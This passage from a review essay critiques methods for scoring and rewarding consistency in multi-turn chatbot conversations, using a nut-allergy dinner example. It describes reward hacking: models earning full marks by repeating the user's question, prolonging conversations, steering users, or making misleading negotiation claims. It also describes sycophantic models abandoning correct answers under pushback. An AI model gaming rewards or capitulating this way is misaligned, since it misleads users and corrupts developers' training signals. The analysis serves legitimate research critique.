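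In Ana's dinner conversation, the method would probably also detect that the model told her to cook the stew on Friday and later on Saturday, because both statements are about the stew and only one day can be right. It would probably miss the conflict between "One guest is allergic to nuts" and "the cake contains almonds". The program would not compare these sentences because they have different subjects, and recognising the conflict also requires knowing that almonds are nuts. The four paragraphs on knives would probably do little to lower the relevance score, which depends only on the sentence in the reply that best matches the user's message.

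The exemption has similar gaps. If Ana says that her fridge is broken and the model sensibly moves the stew to Saturday, her message contains none of the listed words, so the change could count as a contradiction. The same is true if the model corrects its own mistake.

### How strong the evidence for SKG-Eval is

The researchers compared the scores for whole conversations with human ratings. On conversations built from MultiChallenge, the rank correlation was 0.74, compared with 0.61 for a GPT-4o judge that read the history. On MT-Bench, the correlations were 0.73 and 0.66. Replacing the graph's contradiction rules with a standard classifier for pairs of sentences lowered the MultiChallenge correlation to 0.65, so most of the advantage over the judge seems to come from those rules.

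However, the comparison was uneven. The human raters had instructions to judge the whole conversation and to emphasise consistency, the severity of contradictions and respect for earlier commitments, which are largely what SKG-Eval measures. The judge had instructions to rate the current reply from 1 to 5, with consistency as one of several considerations. A judge with the raters' instructions might have done better.

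The paper reports that SKG-Eval's correlation stays stable as MultiChallenge conversations get longer, and one of its groups contains conversations of 31 turns or more. But Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, who made MultiChallenge, say its conversations have at most ten turns. The SKG-Eval paper doesn't explain where the longer ones came from, so its claim about long conversations is hard to accept.

The researchers also had models write every reply, although MultiChallenge tests only the last one. If a user asks to go back to "the plan we had before", the newly written replies may not contain such a plan. Some of the inconsistencies could therefore come from the test rather than the models.

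A second set of tests checks each rule separately. On five kinds of contradiction or drift, SKG-Eval averaged an F1 score of 79.8%, compared with 60.4% for the judge with the history. But the set has only six sessions, which the researchers wrote to trigger particular parts of their own method. In one, "I wash dirty dishes" followed by "I sweep the kitchen floor" is supposed to lower the score, although a person can easily do both.

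The paper also contains an arithmetic error. The researchers used these sessions to rank six models, and SKG-Eval's ranking matched the human one exactly. They report a Kendall's tau of 0.73 for the LLM judge, but its published scores give 0.33. The correct figure makes SKG-Eval look better by comparison, but the error is a reason to want a replication.

The method also still depends on a language model to extract the statements, and the researchers name poor extraction as the most common source of failures. They call the scoring deterministic, but it is deterministic only once the statements are fixed. Laban and colleagues note that models don't always produce the same output for the same input, even with the randomness setting at zero.

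The low cost is attractive for training. Scoring 1,000 turns cost $0.71, compared with $27.10 for the GPT-4o judge given the conversation history. At those prices, 12,800 replies would cost about $9 instead of $347. A cheaper judge would narrow the gap. The one in the *Autorubric* run checked 12,800 short responses for about $12.

Nobody has reported training a model on SKG-Eval, and its formulas would be easy to reward hack. If a model just repeats the user's question, the reply matches the question perfectly, so its relevance score is 1 when there is no reference answer. The reply also contains no factual statements that could contradict the history or be unconnected to it, so those scores are also 1 and the useless reply gets full marks. A developer would need to add a reward for helpfulness so that the model doesn't learn to avoid contradictions by saying nothing.

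### Consistency as a reward for simulated users

*Consistently Simulating Human Personas with Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) used automatic consistency scores to train simulated users, rather than assistants, to stay in character. One failure it describes is a simulated patient with depression who recovers after a few kind words. In earlier work on training a model to teach, the teacher could talk the simulated student into a learning style that was easier to teach, and so earn rewards without teaching better.

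They define three scores, all of which rely on yes/no verdicts from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model:

- Prompt-to-line consistency is the share of the simulated user's lines that fit the persona in its prompt.
- Line-to-line consistency is the share of lines, from the second onward, that conflict with none of the user's earlier lines.
- Q&A consistency uses questions about the persona, such as whether a patient avoids crowds. After each line, the judge infers the answers from the conversation so far, and the score is the share that match the persona.

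If a patient with social anxiety says in one of ten lines that she loves big parties, her prompt-to-line score is 0.9. Calculating that score takes ten verdicts, one per line. The line-to-line score compares every line with every earlier one, which takes 45 verdicts for ten lines and 435 for 30, so the computation grows quickly in long conversations.

To test the judge, 30 people rated conversation excerpts on a six-point scale, which the researchers then reduced to consistent or inconsistent. The judge agreed with people more than people agreed with each other, but the paper's text and tables give different figures. The kappa between the judge and people is 0.400 in the text and 0.552 in the tables, and the kappa among people is 0.063 in the text and 0.303 in the tables. One table row also pairs 49.6% raw agreement with a kappa of 0.504, although kappa can't exceed raw agreement when both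 describe the same ratings. By either set of figures, people agreed little about what counts as consistent, so their ratings were an unreliable standard for testing the judge.

Abdulhai and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with the prompt-to-line score as the reward for each line. In relative terms, the score rose by 58.5% in casual conversation, 20.6% for students and 37.6% for patients. The model had averaged 0.619 in casual conversation before training, so a 58.5% increase would bring it to 0.98. The trained model also did better than versions trained on example conversations or fixed data, and its score stayed high in longer conversations.

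This is direct evidence that a model can learn from a consistency score in live conversations. Every line gets its own reward, so the method doesn't have to find the turn that caused a failure. But the same kind of judge supplied the rewards and measured the result. The researchers report that human ratings support the improvement, but those ratings cover only ten conversations. They also didn't train on the line-to-line score, so the experiment doesn't show whether a reward can reduce self-contradiction. In casual conversation, the untrained model already scored 0.992 on that measure, which left little room for improvement.

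For an assistant, the user's instructions and facts would take the place of the persona. A reward for consistency with them might have discouraged the almond cake, because the judge would compare every reply with the allergy. But a persona is fixed before the conversation starts, while a user adds and withdraws instructions during it, so a developer would also have to keep the list of instructions and facts up to date.

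### Real people are less consistent

A simulated user who never changes may also be unrealistic. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that their reward could penalise justified changes. For example, a patient with a depressed persona could plausibly feel a little better after good advice.

*Evaluating LLM-Simulated Conversations in Modeling Inconsistent and Uncollaborative Behaviors* introduces CoCoEval, a test of whether simulated conversations have the faults of real ones. The researchers took 300 excerpts from real meetings and debates and had models write the next 30 turns for all the speakers. An LLM judge, o4-mini, rated the consistency of the real and simulated continuations from 1 to 10 and counted instances of ten behaviours, including contradictions, misunderstandings, repetition and evasive answers.

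The real conversations averaged 5.2 for consistency. Continuations that GPT-4.1, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4 wrote with an ordinary prompt averaged between 8.2 and 9.8, and on this measure their higher scores made them poorer simulations.

Asking the models for more realistic faults did not work well. The researchers described the ten behaviours and told the models to match how often those behaviours had occurred earlier in the conversation. GPT-4.1's consistency score fell to 1.3, far below that of real people, when it wrote one turn at a time, but was 9.3 when it wrote all 30 turns at once.

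Training GPT-4.1 on real conversations brought its average to 5.3, almost the same as the human score, but its faults were different. It repeated itself far too often, with one speaker agreeing again and again in slightly different words. A developer who looked only at the average would have thought the simulation was realistic.

The judge was reasonably good at rating the consistency of whole conversations. Its scores had a correlation of 0.546 with people's, compared with 0.521 between people. It was much worse at counting the contradictions in each conversation, where its correlation with people was 0.044, though people's correlation with each other was only 0.211. Contradictions were also rare. In 1,080 turns, people marked six on average and the judge marked four, so the test is weak evidence of how well either can find them.

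CoCoEval covers meetings and debates with several speakers, so its figures may not apply to a person chatting with an assistant. However, consistently clear and correct users were also rare in the coding sessions behind *UserSWE*. An assistant trained only with perfectly consistent users gets no practice at noticing when someone contradicts an earlier instruction and asking which instruction they meant.

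## Signals taken from users and from the course of the conversation

Real users may be inconsistent, but their reactions, such as repeating a question, changing the subject or giving up, still contain information about an assistant's mistakes. If software could interpret these reactions, developers would have feedback on far more conversations than people could rate.

But the same reaction can have several causes. *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment* (2026) discusses users who copy a response, which often means they like it. A user who doesn't copy it may dislike it or may have no use for a copy. Ana could love the stew recipe and cook it straight from the screen. A reward model that treated every uncopied response as a failure would partly learn which tasks involve copying.

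### A conversation as a path

Gooding and Grefenstette developed TRACE at Google DeepMind to study the shape of the whole conversation (*Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs*, 2025). TRACE converts each turn into an embedding, like those used to compare responses in UPHELD. The numbers in an embedding work like coordinates, so each turn is a point and the conversation is a path from one point to the next. Turns with similar meanings are close together.

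In one of the paper's examples, a bored user asks the assistant what is on TV. The assistant names the right show but the wrong episode, apologises twice in similar words and answers slowly. The user gives up and talks about a recent purchase. On the path, the two apologies are close together (repetition), the change of subject is a long jump (an abrupt shift), and the last turns are far from the user's stated goal of chatting about TV (drift), while timestamps record the delay.

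The data came from about 2,100 conversations between crowd workers and an assistant, averaging 8.7 turns. The workers wrote down their goal for each conversation and rated their satisfaction on a five-point scale. The table shows how some of the features related to those ratings. A positive coefficient means satisfaction was higher when the feature was higher. The features have different units, so the sizes of the coefficients are not comparable.

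| Feature | What it measures | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum self-similarity | Similarity of the model's two most alike replies | −5.00 |
| Number of turns | Length of the conversation | −0.08 |
| Distance from user | Average distance from the user's message to the reply | −1.33 |
| Semantic cohesion | Average similarity of the user's messages to everything said before | −3.04 |
| Adherence to goal | Average distance from the model's replies to the goal | +2.54 |
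| Trend in goal adherence | How fast that distance grows during the conversation | +10.48 |
| Late volatility | Average jump between neighbouring turns near the end | +1.09 |

Understandably, people were less satisfied when the model repeated itself, when the conversation was long and when the replies were far from what they had asked. Satisfaction was highest when the pauses between turns were moderate.

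The coefficient for semantic cohesion is negative, meaning that more cohesion went with lower satisfaction, but the paper's text says it consistently went with higher satisfaction. The name is also misleading, because the feature describes the user's messages and not the model's replies. If a user had to ask three times for a dessert without nuts, their messages would be very similar to the history and the conversation would count as highly cohesive. That could explain the negative sign, but the researchers may also have made a mistake in the sign or the definition.

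The results for drift are just as awkward, because they don't support the idea that drifting from the goal makes users unhappy. Despite its name, "adherence to goal" measures distance. People were more satisfied when the replies were further from their goal and moving away from it, and when the conversation jumped around near the end. One possible reason is that people described their goals in different language from the conversation, as in "I wanted the model to have a casual conversation".

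### How well the path predicts satisfaction

Gooding and Grefenstette trained a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict a rating from these features. They trained it on all users but one, tested it on the remaining user and repeated this for 76 users. The model had to pick the higher-rated conversation in each of 5,423 pairs.

TRACE was right 68.20% of the time on average, compared with 70.04% for an LLM judge that read the transcript and predicted satisfaction from 1 to 5. A model that combined the two reached 80.17%. TRACE did better than the judge on brainstorming (74.4% against 67.5%), and the judge did better on accessibility support (75.1% against 70.6%).

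The researchers describe TRACE and the judge as comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. But the reported p-value of 0.24 is also compatible with the judge being nearly five points better. The comparison also favoured TRACE in two ways. Its random forest was trained on other users' ratings of their conversations, while the judge had only a prompt, the best of several the researchers tried. TRACE also used the timestamps and the user's stated goal, which the judge did not have, although giving the judge the goal made it slightly worse. A judge fine-tuned on the same ratings would have made a fairer comparison.

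The combined result is the most interesting, but ties may explain part of it. The judge gave whole numbers from 1 to 5, so it must have given many pairs the same score, and the paper doesn't say how it counted these ties. If it counted them as wrong answers, any finer-grained score that broke them would have improved the result.

### Prediction is not training

Gooding and Grefenstette tested only whether the TRACE score predicts ratings of conversations that had already taken place. Despite the paper's title, they did not train a conversational model on TRACE, so their question of whether optimising for the score would produce conversations that people prefer remains open. Fitting the predictor required about 2,100 human ratings, though it could then score new conversations without more.

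A feature that predicts satisfaction may not cause it. Long conversations had lower ratings, perhaps because users with unsolved problems kept going. A model in training could shorten its conversations by discouraging further questions without solving the user's problem. It could also avoid repetition by rewording the same unhelpful apology.

TRACE would also miss many of the failures that matter most for consistency. "Cook the stew on Friday" and "Cook the stew on Saturday" have nearly the same embedding, and an almond cake is close in meaning to a request for dessert. The penalty for repetition could even discourage consistency, because a model has to repeat a correct answer to stay consistent with it.

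### Splitting one rating among the turns

TRACE gives one score to a whole conversation, which doesn't identify the turn at fault. *Aligning Dialogue Agents with Global Feedback* (2025) introduces LLM-GELI, which uses a language model to score each reply. OpenAI's o3-mini reads the transcript and the person's overall rating, then divides the rating among the replies so that their scores add up to it. If Ana gave her conversation 2 out of 10, o3-mini might assign +4 to the reply about the stew, −3 to the almond cake, −1 to the timetable and +2 to the shopping list. Another version also gives o3-mini descriptions of the listener's face, gaze and voice.

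The researchers used these scores to train a small reward model that reads only text, then trained Llama 2 with that model's rewards. The ratings came from people in 1,656 video calls, who said afterwards how positive they felt. The method therefore needs one human rating per conversation instead of one per turn.

Crowd workers compared the models' replies and chose which model they would talk to again. On new excerpts from the calls, they chose the untrained model 16.3% of the time, the text-only version 20.0% and the version with facial and vocal cues 21.3%. An older method with hand-written rules for interpreting facial expressions did slightly better, at 23.3%. On a set of artificial conversations, they chose the text-only version less often than the untrained model.

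In emotional-support conversations, training may have made the model's replies less sensible. People chose the version with facial and vocal cues more often than the untrained model (39.9% against 17.1%), but they judged fewer of its replies sensible (77.0% against 92.0%). The reward was based on how positive people had felt, so it did little to encourage sensible replies. Each result comes from a single training run.

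The split can also be wrong even when the parts add up. If o3-mini overlooked the nut allergy, it could give the almond cake a positive score and attribute Ana's low rating to the shopping list.

### Learning which turns lead to success

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Turn-wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction*, train a second model to score each turn while the main model is being trained. This scorer starts as a copy of the main model. A token's score is the logarithm of the ratio of the scorer's probability for that token to a fixed reference model's probability for it, multiplied by a constant. A reply's score is the sum of its token scores, and a conversation's score is the sum of its reply scores. Training adjusts the scorer so that successful conversations get high totals.

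The better of their two versions uses the scores only to divide up the actual outcome. For a reply with score *r*ₖ, the reward is

outcome × e^(*r*ₖ/η) / (e^(*r*₁/η) + e^(*r*₂/η) + …)

where η controls how evenly the replies share the reward. Suppose three replies have scores of 2, 1 and 0, the outcome is 0.8 and η is 1. The replies then get about 0.53, 0.20 and 0.07, which add up to 0.8.

The researchers trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model with simulated users on three tasks. Compared with giving every reply the same reward, the method raised accuracy in maths tutoring from 29.1% to 32.5%, correct medical diagnoses from 65.1% to 69.2%, and the overlap between a written document and its target from 37.4 to 44.8. These figures are for one of three training algorithms, and with another, maths accuracy rose by only 0.3 points.

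The paper reports a 34.4% relative improvement in maths, measured by a score that subtracts points for length. The trained model used less than half as many tokens, so shorter replies account for much of the gain.

To check the turn scores, three experts agreed on the best and worst reply in each of 32 conversations. The learned scores matched 48 of their 64 choices, compared with 16 expected by chance. Gemini 3.0 Pro matched 58 simply by reading the conversations. In training, the learned scores did better than an LLM judge, but that judge was a much smaller Qwen model. A strong judge might have produced better rewards, at a higher cost.

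This method needs no human ratings of turns, but it needs an outcome for every conversation. The tasks had correct answers, target documents or known diagnoses, and an LLM judge scored the maths and medical results. For Ana's dinner, someone would still have to decide whether the conversation had succeeded.

### Credit with the benefit of hindsight

In *SOTOPIA-RL*, Yu, Qi and colleagues (2025) trained a model for role-played social situations, such as negotiations, in which each character has a private goal. GPT-4o read each finished conversation and judged how much every utterance had contributed to the character's goal, to the relationship and to learning new information. The researchers multiplied each contribution by the conversation's overall score on that dimension, put the three results on the same scale and averaged them. They then taught a reward model to predict these averages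 from the conversation so far, which allowed it to score new utterances during training.

The improvement depended both on rewarding utterances separately and on judging them with knowledge of how the conversation ended. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 6.76 out of 10 for achieving its goals in a set of hard scenarios. Giving every utterance the same reward lowered this to 5.61. The full method raised it to 7.81, but the score was only 6.69 when GPT-4o labelled each utterance without seeing how the conversation ended. With GPT-4o as the other character, the trained 7-billion-parameter model scored 7.17 and GPT-4o itself scored 6.97.

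Yu and colleagues say the improvement is not reward hacking, because it appeared with five judges, five partners and human raters. But the gains were smaller in the human ratings than in GPT-4o's. From an earlier method to the new one, the score from GPT-4o rose by 0.97 points (6.84 to 7.81) and the score from people by 0.48 (5.41 to 5.89). Rewarding the other two dimensions as well as the goal, rather than the goal alone, raised the GPT-4o score by 0.60 points but the human score by 0.09. People rated only 28 conversations per method.

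The model's behaviour also changed in ways that the reward did not cover. Its average utterance grew from 37 words to 77. Across all scenarios, its score for keeping secrets fell from −0.09 to −0.61 on a scale from −10 to 0, a small drop but a sign that it was revealing more.

The method needs no new human labels for training. The researchers had refined GPT-4o's instructions using existing human annotations, and they checked its utterance scores against those of four people on 20 conversations. GPT-4o's scores correlated with people's at 0.64 to 0.77, while people's scores correlated with each other's at 0.72 to 0.93. But these scores rate how much an utterance helped a character, not how honest it was. As Yu and colleagues point out, a misleading claim can help someone win a negotiation, so rewarding progress towards the goal can also reward misleading claims.

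### The user's next message

A user's next reply can also serve as feedback on a response. Zhao, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction*, trained customer-service agents this way. A simulated user labelled each of its messages with a purpose, and the agent didn't see the label. The agent's previous actions scored +1 if the user confirmed something, provided requested information or finished the conversation; −1 if the user asked for clarification, challenged a solution or changed the goal; and 0 if the message was vague. The researchers compared this score with those from other attempts at the same task, then added it, at half weight, to a reward for whether the task succeeded.

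Compared with rewarding success alone, the average success rate across nine tests rose by 5.9 percentage points for an 8-billion-parameter model and 10.2 points for a 14-billion-parameter one. Nearly all of the larger model's gain came from two telecoms support tests, where its success rates rose from 26.3% to 83.6% and from 50.6% to 82.7%. For the smaller model, replacing the reactions with random ones removed the gain on telecoms, so the content of the reactions evidently mattered.

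This training needed no human labels because a program could check the final state of the customer's account or device, and the simulated user supplied the purpose of each message. Real users don't label their messages, so a developer would need another model to interpret them. Zhao and colleagues note that earlier work with real users' reactions led to reward hacking when training went too far. They gave reactions a low weight so that the verified result would matter more.

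### A reward for learning about the user

A user's reaction can reveal something about the user as well as about the last reply. *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards a model for learning what kind of user it is talking to. In the main experiment, the model acts as a teacher for a simulated student who prefers either stories or hands-on activities. After each exchange, a separate model estimates the probability of each preference, and the teacher's reward is the increase in the probability of the student's true preference. A question that raises this probability from 0.5 to 0.9 gives a reward of 0.4, while a further question that raises it to 0.95 gives only 0.05.

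Gemini 1.5 Pro compared the resulting lessons with those from a model trained without the curiosity reward. It rated the new model's lessons as better personalised 75.25% of the time, but as higher in overall quality only 40.25% of the time. Rewarding the increase in log probability gave a better balance, with 74% for personalisation and 57.5% for quality.

Small changes to the reward had large effects on behaviour. One version rewarded the teacher model for the accuracy of its estimate at every turn, rather than for the improvement in accuracy, and the teacher learned to prolong conversations to collect more reward. Another version rewarded certainty whether or not the estimate was right. That teacher pushed hands-on activities even on a student who had asked for stories, because a student who went along with them was easier to classify.

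The method needs the user's true type, which the researchers knew because they had assigned it. With real users, a developer would have to ask or guess. The method also rewards the model only for learning about the user, not for acting on that information later. It might teach a model to ask Ana about allergies at the start, but once she had mentioned her nut allergy, the curiosity reward would not penalise the model for suggesting an almond cake.

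### When the user is pleased and the answer is wrong

Most of these signals measure whether the user is happy or the conversation is going smoothly, not whether the model is consistent. Suppose Ana asks whether her guest can eat marzipan, and the model correctly says no because it contains almonds. Ana says she is sure marzipan is only sugar. The model apologises and agrees, so Ana thanks it and gives the conversation full marks.

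The model has abandoned a correct answer for no good reason, but Ana's thanks would score +1 as a confirmation, and dividing her rating among the replies could give the apology part of the credit. If the model had kept its answer, she might have challenged it again, which would have scored −1 and made the conversation longer and more repetitive.

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found evidence of this conflict. They instructed GPT-5.4-mini to be objective, mildly sycophantic or strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with a baseline given no such instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly challenged its answers to factual questions, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the baseline 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%.

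Nearly 400 people then used one of the four versions to discuss political topics or get feedback on emails. They found the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. Their final emails did not differ significantly in quality between versions.

These people did not rate the conversations in which the model abandoned correct answers, so the study doesn't directly show that they would have liked them. The objective version may also have been less pleasant for reasons unrelated to accuracy, such as its tone. Neither sycophantic version was significantly more satisfying than the ordinary model. Training on satisfaction might therefore not make a model much more sycophantic, but it could reduce the firmness that kept the objective version accurate.

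Ordinary models already give in to users often. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment by Laban and colleagues in which models reversed about 46% of their answers after a simple "are you sure?", and their accuracy fell by 17% on average. In *FIGS*, eight newer models failed between 26.2% and 64.4% of the sycophancy scenarios. In 94% of the failures that the judge cited, the problem came after the first reply, so a test of first replies alone would have missed it.

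Rewarding models for disagreeing would not solve the problem either. *FIGS* also includes scenarios in which the user deserves support. When the researchers told the models to focus on facts, all of them became less sycophantic, but they also became more likely to withhold justified support. About half of these new failures were severe.
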